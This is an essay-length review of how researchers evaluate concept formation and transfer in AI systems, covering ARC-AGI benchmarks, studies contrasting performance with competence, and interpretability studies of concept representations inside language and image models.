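Now suppose Ana turns out to have played a very similar card game for years, so her prior knowledge of cards was 0.7. Her result for cards drops to 1.0 and her average to 1.1. Prior knowledge is much harder to estimate for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, because nobody knows how much of a given solution it had before the test began.

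No one can calculate the real formula, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for a task. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. Each of its puzzles gives only a few examples and assumes only basic knowledge of things like objects, shapes and small numbers, which children typically have by age four. ARC Prize now requires an AGI to match human learning efficiency, which at least provides a standard for judging efficiency.

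*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. The same doubt applies to understanding concepts. Someone who took ten years to grasp limits in mathematics may now use the concept as flexibly as someone who grasped it in a day. Efficiency matters more when someone has to learn a concept on the spot, and testing for it helps avoid mistaking stored answers for understanding.

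### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, how someone does on a particular test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates the difference with two students, one who cheats and does well without knowing the subject, and one who knows the subject but panics and fails.

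A program can also do well on a test without the ability it is meant to measure, usually without anyone intending it. The networks that solved RAVEN puzzles from the answer choices alone had found a shortcut, a pattern in the test that leads to right answers but is unrelated to that ability. Another problem is contamination, which occurs when the training data include the test questions or very similar ones. It can happen even if the test questions stay secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, during a check of Gemini 3's results on ARC-AGI, the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the usual colours in ARC-AGI, but the prompt had contained only numbers and had not mentioned the test. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI material, though Chollet and colleagues could not determine how much this helped.

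One way to look for shortcuts is to ask for the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models simple puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, each built around a concept such as "inside" or "above", and asked them to state the rule they used. One puzzle's intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the colours as numbers, instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. That rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary. Mitchell, who took part in the study, reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that when the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time,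 compared with about 90% for people.

Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one cannot be real competence. A network that had learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition even if no human adds that way, whereas a table of memorised sums would not. Gemini's rule can be criticised for its lack of generality, not only because people would not have chosen it. Renumbering the colours could change which shapes the rule removes, even though it makes no difference to what is on top or at the bottom.

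Underestimating competence is just as easy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Millière and Rathkopf describe similar cases in language models. Some models do badly when researchers ask them which of two sentences is grammatical, even though they assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. In one comparison, people seemed to handle deeply nested sentences better than models, but the people had first received training and feedback. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

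It is sometimes unclear which error researchers are making. GPT models did well on letter puzzles like Hofstadter's but much worse when Mitchell and her collaborator Martha Lewis shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models' grasp of analogy was fragile. Other researchers replied that solving the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which those models did badly for unrelated reasons. Researchers could test this reply by giving the models a counting tool and seeing whether the gap in performance closes.

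### Lessons from babies and a horse

Mitchell proposed a remedy in the article *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026), which draws on research with babies and animals. They can't explain their thinking either, and observers readily read too much into what they do. Mitchell's advice to AI researchers is to:

1. watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in whatever they study
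2. doubt every explanation, including their own, and run control experiments to test the alternatives
3. vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up
4. find out how the system gets its answers
5. separate performance from competence
6. study the errors, and publish results that go against the hypothesis.

The standard example of a control experiment is the test of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using slight changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping.

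Research on babies shows how long such checking can take. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. This looked like an early preference for kindness. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down, and when both scenes had a bounce, they chose evenly. The original study's lead researcher responded with new experiments in 2015, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

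AI researchers rarely go through so many rounds, and companies release new models so often that the one being studied may be out of date before the second round. But simpler checks are quick. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which changing the order of multiple-choice answers could affect the results. Errors are also informative. GPT-4's training to predict text led it to make more mistakes when the correct answer was an unusual piece of text than on equivalent tasks with a more common answer.

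### Do critics keep raising the standard?

People who are impressed by recent models see much of this as an excuse. They complain that when a machine passes a test, critics find fault with the test and propose a harder one, but when it fails, critics take the failure at face value. If critics always do this, no result can count in the machine's favour. Millière and Rathkopf find some truth in the complaint. They point out that researchers use the distinction between performance and competence almost exclusively to explain away language models' successes, whereas psychologists use it to explain away both successes and failures in people. ARC-AGI is an obvious target for the complaint, since a harder version followed soon after an OpenAI model passed 85% on the first.

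The best reply to this complaint is that passing a test is only evidence of the ability. When Pfungst exposed Clever Hans, he showed that the horse's tapping was poor evidence of arithmetic, without raising the standard for arithmetic itself. Psychologists are just as suspicious of babies' test results, so the suspicion is not simply a prejudice against machines. But critics who revise a test should name a specific way to pass it without the ability, and then check whether the machine used it. The researchers who rebuilt the RAVEN answer sets did both. The complaint is fair against critics who do neither and merely decide afterwards that the task never required understanding.

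Chollet has also said in advance when the tests can stop changing. In his view, AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is severe, because a machine could outdo people at nearly everything and still fail over a single weakness that testers had searched for. People would fail the reverse test, since it is simple to find tasks that are easy for a computer and hard for a person. A fairer test of flexible concepts would count only the gaps that come from weak concepts, not from poor vision or memory, and would measure how large those gaps are.

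Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that researchers stop giving AI systems tests designed for humans and develop new ones specifically for AI. If they are right that a high score on a human intelligence test reveals little about a language model, critics can't conclude much from a low score either. But flexible conceptual understanding means doing about as well as people do, so some comparison with people is unavoidable.

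Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that many claims about AGI are subjective because there is no clear framework for measuring progress. Both sides could make their claims less subjective if, before the test, they named the system and the target, chose the controls, agreed to give people and machines the same instructions and practice, and stated which result would change their minds. Most published evaluations do much less than this, and according to Mitchell almost all report only how many answers the model got right.

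## How do present AI systems do on tests of abstraction and transfer?

### Letter strings

In 2023 the psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved letter-string puzzles like Hofstadter's about as accurately as people did. In 2024 Lewis and Mitchell tried such puzzles with shuffled alphabets. Beger and colleagues report that this was one of several changes that made GPT-3 and GPT-4 less accurate but made no difference to people.

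Webb's group blamed these failures on poor counting and tested that explanation with a version of GPT-4 that could count reliably by writing and running code. It did about as well as people. This is good evidence against the idea that the models only repeated patterns from the familiar alphabet, but weaker evidence about what GPT-4 can do alone, because the human participants could not run code.

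Mitchell, the psychologist Claire Stevenson and others tested transfer more directly in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2026). They gave children, adults and language models the same letter-string puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the Greek alphabet, then a list of arbitrary symbols. The children and adults coped easily with the unfamiliar symbols, but the models did not. The work goes back to 2024, though, and the models tested are now several generations old.

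### Coloured grids

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format and harder rules, though Chollet and colleagues checked that people with no training can solve every puzzle in it. People averaged 64% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

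Much smaller systems have caught up too. In the foundation's yearly competition, the best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In the 2026 results, released on 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Three other teams also passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a network of only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after being trained from scratch. A program of that size can do little besides grid puzzles, so a system can solve a fair share of ARC-AGI-2 without broad concepts.

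### Right answers and intended rules

These scores measure only whether the final grid is right. In one study, Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule, and the results were more mixed than their overall comparison between models and people suggests.

ConceptARC is a set of 480 grid puzzles meant to be easy for people, with 30 for each of 16 basic concepts. In one study, AI models received the grids as tables of numbers, with one number per colour. OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the grids right on one attempt, compared with 73% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 got 60%.

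In one puzzle, the solver sees a single row of colours and has to return the one in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort their code numbers and return the second smallest. This rule fits every example and happens to give the right answer, but it doesn't use the colours' positions. When the models had a code tool, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and from Gemini, and about 19% of those from Claude, came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people, the figure was about 7%.

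The figure for people is uncertain because the researchers could not classify another 19% or so of the human rules, which participants had left out or written unclearly. If all of those were shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, level with o3's. That is unlikely. The wording of the rules is also some evidence of a difference, since the human rules more often referred to shapes, lines and objects, while the models' rules more often referred to cells, rows and values. But people had seen pictures and the models had seen numbers, which lend themselves to numerical shortcuts, and nobody has tested people on the number tables.

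When the models were given pictures instead, their scores fell sharply. Without tools, o3 solved about 6% of the puzzles, and with a code tool it solved 29%. Yet it stated the intended rule for 40% of them. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% but produced the right grid for only 5.8%. So the models often found the right rule but failed to apply it, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid. Counting correct grids overstated the models' ability when the puzzles were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as pictures.

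None of these models is current, and the researchers did not use the highest reasoning settings. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only a little over half the cases. The overall rates were stable, so the averages are better evidence than any single odd rule, including Claude's.

### Five uses of one rule

A person who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests for this ability. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term Mancoridis and colleagues introduced in 2025 for correct answers that give a false impression of understanding.

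One ARC-AGI-1 puzzle uses three-by-three grids with one grey cell in each row. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. PotARCin asks a model to use such a rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries out the rule on any suitable grid (definition)
- judge whether each of five finished pairs follows the rule (classification)
- make up a new pair that follows it (generation)
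- repair a pair that breaks it (editing)
- start from a finished grid and work out what the original could have been (inversion).

For the grey-cell puzzle, inversion means using the coloured rows to put each grey cell back in its place. Programs check all the answers, and a model passes a puzzle only if it gets all five parts right. Five models attempted the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

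| Model | Usual test | All five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84–89% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84–89% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |

Claude and Gemini do about equally well on the usual test, but their scores differ by 20 points on the longer one. Kimi scores lowest on the usual test but passes as many puzzles as Claude. No model passed more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

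Some of the drop arises because a model must pass all five parts. One that gets each part right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five only 59% of the time. To measure how much of the drop had other causes, the team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had passed in full. Trying all five parts once produced at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying one part five times did so in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it nearly disappears without the generation part (15.0% against 14.4%). Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore look like unreliability that repeating any one part would also have exposed.

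Beger and colleagues put more weight on another finding, that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The researchers looked at cases where a model wrote a correct program, meaning one that passed the puzzle's own examples and test, but gave a wrong answer in another part. The program and answer agreed in only 21% of these cases, partly because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a fully correct program. The models also began every part in a fresh session, so they had to work out the rule again from the examples without seeing the program they had written. A person with an ordinary memory would not have to do this. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. It seems to find the right rule sometimes and miss it at other times, which is a real weakness but a different one from having a rule and failing to understand it.

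The study also has no human scores for comparison. Team members checked that the new puzzles were solvable in the usual format, but no group of ordinary people took the five-part test. Many people who understand a rule could not write it as a Python program. The models mostly ran on low reasoning settings as well.

The most telling result is that when a wrong pair in the new puzzles came from a human error, the models accepted it between 47% and 71% of the time, far more often than they accepted most pairs that a program had spoiled. Human errors tend to come from a slightly different reading of the rule, so rejecting them takes a precise grasp of the rule. In the models' defense, a few examples can fit more than one rule, so a pair that breaks the intended rule may obey another reasonable one.

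PotARCin covers using a concept in several ways, but not stretching one. The team kept all new examples close to the originals and left conceptual slippage, the subject of Hofstadter's *xyz* puzzle, for later work. Only about 3% of the models' programs were correct on versions of the puzzles that extended the rule, for instance to wider grids. The team does not count this against the models, since the examples don't indicate which extension the puzzle-maker had in mind.

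### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games. Players are told which actions are available, such as moving or clicking, but not what the actions do or how to win. They have to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The public games have between six and ten levels, and later levels can add new rules, so players also have to apply what they learned in earlier ones.

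ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested the games on 458 members of the public in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. Nobody played the same game twice. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people beat each one, not that a typical person beats them all. All ten people who played the easiest public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. Across the 25 public games, the published counts add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%.

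The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that a system completes, the formula is:

*Score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum*

If the human figure is 20 actions, an AI that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error scores close to zero. Counting actions also puts part of Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence into practice, because actions are the experience a player uses up while learning the game. The formula leaves out prior knowledge, which Chollet also wanted to divide by. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games in training would get the same score as one that had not, if both took the same number of actions.

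ARC Prize originally took the human baseline for each level from the second-best player and capped each level's score at 100%. But in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of moves out of reach, and a single bad level lowered the total of a player who had beaten the baseline on every other level. ARC Prize now uses the median among players who completed the level and caps each level's score at 115%, so a good level can make up for a poor one. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

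### How the first models failed

The technology news site The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games when they came out. The ARC Prize Foundation then reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of failure, all related to concepts.

Most often the models identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In one game the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Within six moves Opus had identified that one action turned the bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out how to use them together to copy the pattern.

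The models also mistook new games for old ones. They explained unfamiliar rules by comparing them with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many other games, then wasted moves testing what would have worked in those games. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combining keys was Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. The models made analogies freely, but they based them on surface resemblance and were too reluctant to give them up. Hofstadter and Mitchell's warning about letting concepts slip without pressure from the situation applies well to these recordings.

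A model could also win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the error, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept applying the same theory and made no progress.

### The dispute over harnesses

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within a few months, but the harness used to run the models became a point of dispute. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI then ran its model again with two settings available to any developer. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, which the official harness had discarded after every action, and the other summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that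 the score rose to 38.3%.

Chollet responded by ruling out any harness that was built for ARC-AGI-3 or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are open to all customers, provided that testers report them and their cost. He had good reason to exclude the specialized harnesses, because the understanding in them can belong mostly to whoever wrote them. At the launch, The Decoder had described a hand-made harness that took a model to 97.1% on a familiar game but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one.

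Since September the foundation has published two scores, one using its standard harness and one using a "provider adapter". The standard harness is the same for every company, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the company's own tools to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The adapter runs were also nearly four times as fast.

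The gap of 37 points comes from what the model still has available at the next move, not from the concepts it learned in training, because both sets of runs used the same model. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only their own notes to go on would also play badly, even if they still understood what a maze is. The people in the San Francisco tests had no notepad, but they remembered what they had been thinking, so in that respect the adapter is closer to the conditions they played under.

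ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which gives the model everything it needs as long as it writes down the right things. This view has some merit, since deciding what to write down means picking out what matters, which is a form of abstraction. The standard harness is clearly better for comparing companies. The adapter score seems a fairer measure of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game at all, and it answers that question for games of this kind.

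With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected machines to keep using more actions than people even after they could finish the games. The median covers only players who completed the level, and many did not, so Astra was beating the typical successful player. But the comparison favors Astra in one way, because participants earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using few actions, so they had little reason to stop and think before trying something.

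Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It reduced each screen to a kind of shorthand algebra that recorded where objects were, how they affected one another and which steps remained. One plan for a game with sliding arms reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the arms. Another note records the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faces and that the player is carrying nothing. Earlier models had written similar notes, but Astra's were denser and more exact. Astra also described the game it was actually playing, whereas GPT-5.5 had described its game in terms of Breakout. The notes show only what the model wrote down, and the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from the testers.

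In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it built a small set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for fighting, then one to predict the guards' patrols, and it used another to compare its predictions with what happened. This looks much like a person extending an idea when it no longer covers the situation. But the human participants had no comparable tools, and the foundation credits the result to the model and its tools together.

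### Where the scores stand

Other companies have since caught up, and the gap between harnesses remains. The standard scores below come from Faisal, and the rest come from ARC Prize.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best official score | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
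| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | – |

The last two rows are the most informative about transfer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, solve about four in five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which would have been a record a year earlier. The games in ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same basic knowledge of objects, shapes and small numbers, yet these models make almost no progress in them. The harness may account for part of this, and the games also need memory and planning. Still, being able to find a rule from given examples evidently does not make a model able to find one by exploring. The leading models were uneven in the same way until recently. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and no model scored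 above 90% on the games until September. The newer models may have a more general ability, or their developers may have trained them for such games.

Smaller systems do better when designed for the games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Chen's team came second, 1.4 points behind. A $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The winner of the paper contest again concerned memory. It describes a model that can use code to search a complete record of everything it has seen and done.

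### Why the test's makers do not call this AGI

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when Astra came close to one. It calls Astra a noticeable step up in what leading models can do, and real progress towards generalisation. But its definition of AGI covers any skill that people can acquire, and the games test a narrow range of skills. The games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed, achievable goal. Many things people learn to do, such as raising a child or running a shop, have none of these properties.

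This reasoning is sound, but people who rely on it concede a good deal. Those who doubted that language models could form new concepts on the spot used to point to ARC-AGI as the test of whether they could. The remaining doubts must be about wider or messier settings, or about what happens inside the model. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones. That is harder, and it is not obvious that ordinary people would do well at it.

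### Real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on much less tidy tasks, taken from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. The best result came from two Claude models, which matched a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre.

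The model with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 fell well short of a competent employee, and a 17-point difference between two models did not show up in their benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Picking out the key finding from a mass of results is a plain case of abstraction. Sticking with a first attempt resembles what Opus did with its teleporting click, except that a player eventually learns from the game that something is wrong, while the writer of a research report has to notice unaided that it misses the point. ARC-AGI-3 can't test whether a system would notice this unaided, because its games always have a definite goal and a player with a bad theory finds out at the next level.

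The result does not clearly show a failure of concepts, however, because Epoch's standard is that of a trained professional in a specialised field, which most people would not meet either. New employees also take months to learn what their colleagues consider important, and a model that starts the task without that experience has had no chance to learn it. Hong's test is closer to measuring AGI under OpenAI's work-based definition than to measuring flexible conceptual understanding. To test such understanding more fairly, researchers could give a model and capable people from outside the field the same unfamiliar task and briefing, then compare what each took to be the point.

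## What do we know about concepts inside the models?

We can't tell from a high score on ARC-AGI-3, or from Astra's symbolic notes, whether a model works more like a table of stored answers or more like a formula that covers new cases. Asking the model is no more reliable. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes the last digit. But when researchers asked how it had got 95, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

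Researchers look for concepts inside the network. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Dozens of layers update these lists in turn, and components called attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. Researchers can record or overwrite any of the numbers, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

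### Finding a concept in a network

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to predict whether a concept is present. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used texts that discussed values in the abstract to fit probes for ten values, such as curiosity and equality, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The probes also responded to concrete stories about the same values. A story about curiosity, for example, might describe children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic, without mentioning curiosity. This suggests that the models represent a value and its instances similarly. But GPT-4o wrote the abstract texts and some of the stories, so the probes may partly have picked up its phrasing.

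*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two general weaknesses of probes. First, a probe can do well by memorising individual words. Researchers check for this by fitting another probe to random labels for the same words. If that probe does nearly as well, the original result means little. Second, even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

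Probes can also detect only the concepts that researchers thought to test for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. People name each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. This can reveal concepts that nobody expected, but the names are interpretations. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether such dictionaries recover a network's true concept directions.

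Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by removing it, strengthening it, or replacing it with activations from another prompt, and then watching the output. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the direction for a value, the models' decisions in concrete situations shifted, but their judgments of abstract texts about the same value did not. The direction therefore had a causal effect, but a narrower one than its name suggests. Interventions can also mislead because a large change may put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, and removing a feature may have little effect if another part of the network can do the same job.

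### Concepts shared across languages

Some of the best evidence for abstract concepts comes from multilingual models. Anthropic found that its Claude models use some of the same features in English, French and Chinese. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each language. Much the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite each time, while separate features represented the language. The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. However, they had to boost the synonym features to six times their usual strength, so the model was not operating under normal conditions.

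*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It found hundreds of neurons that track the language and tens that track the concept or attribute in question. English is Claude 3.5 Haiku's default language for output, but models don't seem to simply translate everything into English first. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations even in models trained without English or any other dominant language.

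Translation is a fairly easy case, because "small" and "petit" occur in similar contexts. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to inference by giving Llama and Qwen models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asking for the word. In the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 70B, they found a set of directions that kept the same relations between concepts when the examples in the prompt changed. They then garbled a description and restored the model's activations along only those directions, using values from a run with the intact description. This reversed up to 98% of the resulting drop in the log-probability of the right word. Removing the directions made the model worse at the task but still able to do it in part, so it had other ways to reach the answer.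 The effects were clearer in larger models.

### Symbols that nobody programmed

Copycat's designers supplied its concepts of "leftmost" and "successor". In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for similar concepts in Llama3-70B, whose designers hadn't supplied any. They used two patterns, ABA and ABB, which psychologists have used to study rule learning in seven-month-old babies, and filled them with random tokens. For example, after "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", "key hat" should continue with "key". The model got 95% right after two examples.

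The researchers found three groups of attention heads that perform the task. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens in an example and mark each one by its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in the later layers find the token with that role in the current sequence. To test this, the team copied activations between prompts in which the same token had different roles, and the answers changed as expected. Removing the most important heads first quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas starting with the least important heads in the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

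The roles were not perfectly abstract, since the activations still carried some information about the particular tokens. The task also needs only one relation, sameness. Still, the result is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat associations between particular words.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to see when such roles develop. They swapped the internal marker for A with the one for B and measured how often the answer changed to match the other rule. The rate was near 0% for networks trained on 200 different examples and 100% for those trained on 100,000. The type of network mattered little, as even simple networks without attention heads developed the roles if the training data were varied enough.

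One of their experiments shows why it is worth looking inside the networks. In some training sets, each word always had the same role, so a network could succeed by memorising which words were As and which were Bs. Networks trained this way scored close to 100% on similar sequences, but swapping the markers almost never changed their answers. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed, but those with a larger one could still do the task. Networks with a small vocabulary could also start with a shortcut and develop abstract roles long after their scores had stopped improving.

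### One concept in several pieces

A model can represent a relation abstractly and still rely on something else to answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, including "opposite" and "cause", in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They compared the attention heads that contributed most to the right answer with the heads whose activity best tracked the relation regardless of format. In each model, at most four heads ranked in the top 20 on both measures.

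The heads that drove the answers represented "opposite" in nearly unrelated directions for open and multiple-choice questions. In one test, a mixed prompt led Llama 3.1 70B to translate "salty" into French, and the researchers tried to make it give the opposite instead. Adding activations from the answer-driving heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when the activations came from open English questions. When they came from multiple-choice questions, they raised the probability of an opening bracket, which begins a multiple-choice answer, by 53 points. Activations from the format-independent heads raised "sweet" by 35 points even when they came from multiple-choice questions. But those heads could only strengthen a relation already present in the prompt, and had almost no effect without examples.

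This complicates the finding about symbols. Yang and colleagues report that their middle-layer heads are largely the same ones other researchers had identified as driving answers in such tasks. Yang's team used a single prompt format, so the roles A and B may be less general than they look.

Image models also often represent the same change differently in different kinds of image. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 models on changes such as going from two to three, shown with dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits or spheres. Every model represented each change by a consistent direction within one kind of image, but the directions for different kinds matched better than chance in only 46.9% of cases. Models trained to match pictures with captions did better than those trained only to label pictures, perhaps because the word "three" connects images that look nothing alike.

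*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that standard training tends to produce such fragments and to entangle them with unrelated ones. A network could then solve a task without representing the solution well, and making the network larger might not fix the problem. The results for image models support the claim about poor representation more than the claim about size, because the models with the clearest directions within each kind of image also had the most consistent directions between kinds.

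### ConceptARC at Scale

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, studied both models' scores and their internal representations on the same puzzles. They wrote a program that generates grid puzzles from a layout, a way of choosing objects, and an operation to perform on them. For example, a puzzle may show a hollow rectangle surrounded by small markers, and the solver must recolour whatever is inside. If the program instead chooses the objects above a reference object, the puzzle tests the concept "above". The set has 1,600 tasks, 100 for each of the 16 concepts in the original ConceptARC. Each task has three worked examples and ten test inputs, and the team checked every task by hand.

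Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested (models whose parameters anyone can download), getting 63.5% of the test inputs right. Google's Gemma-4-31B got 58.0% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got 45.4%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on "center" but only 40% on "order", 36% on "same or different" and 33% on "count". The leading closed models would probably score higher, judging by their results on ARC-AGI-2.

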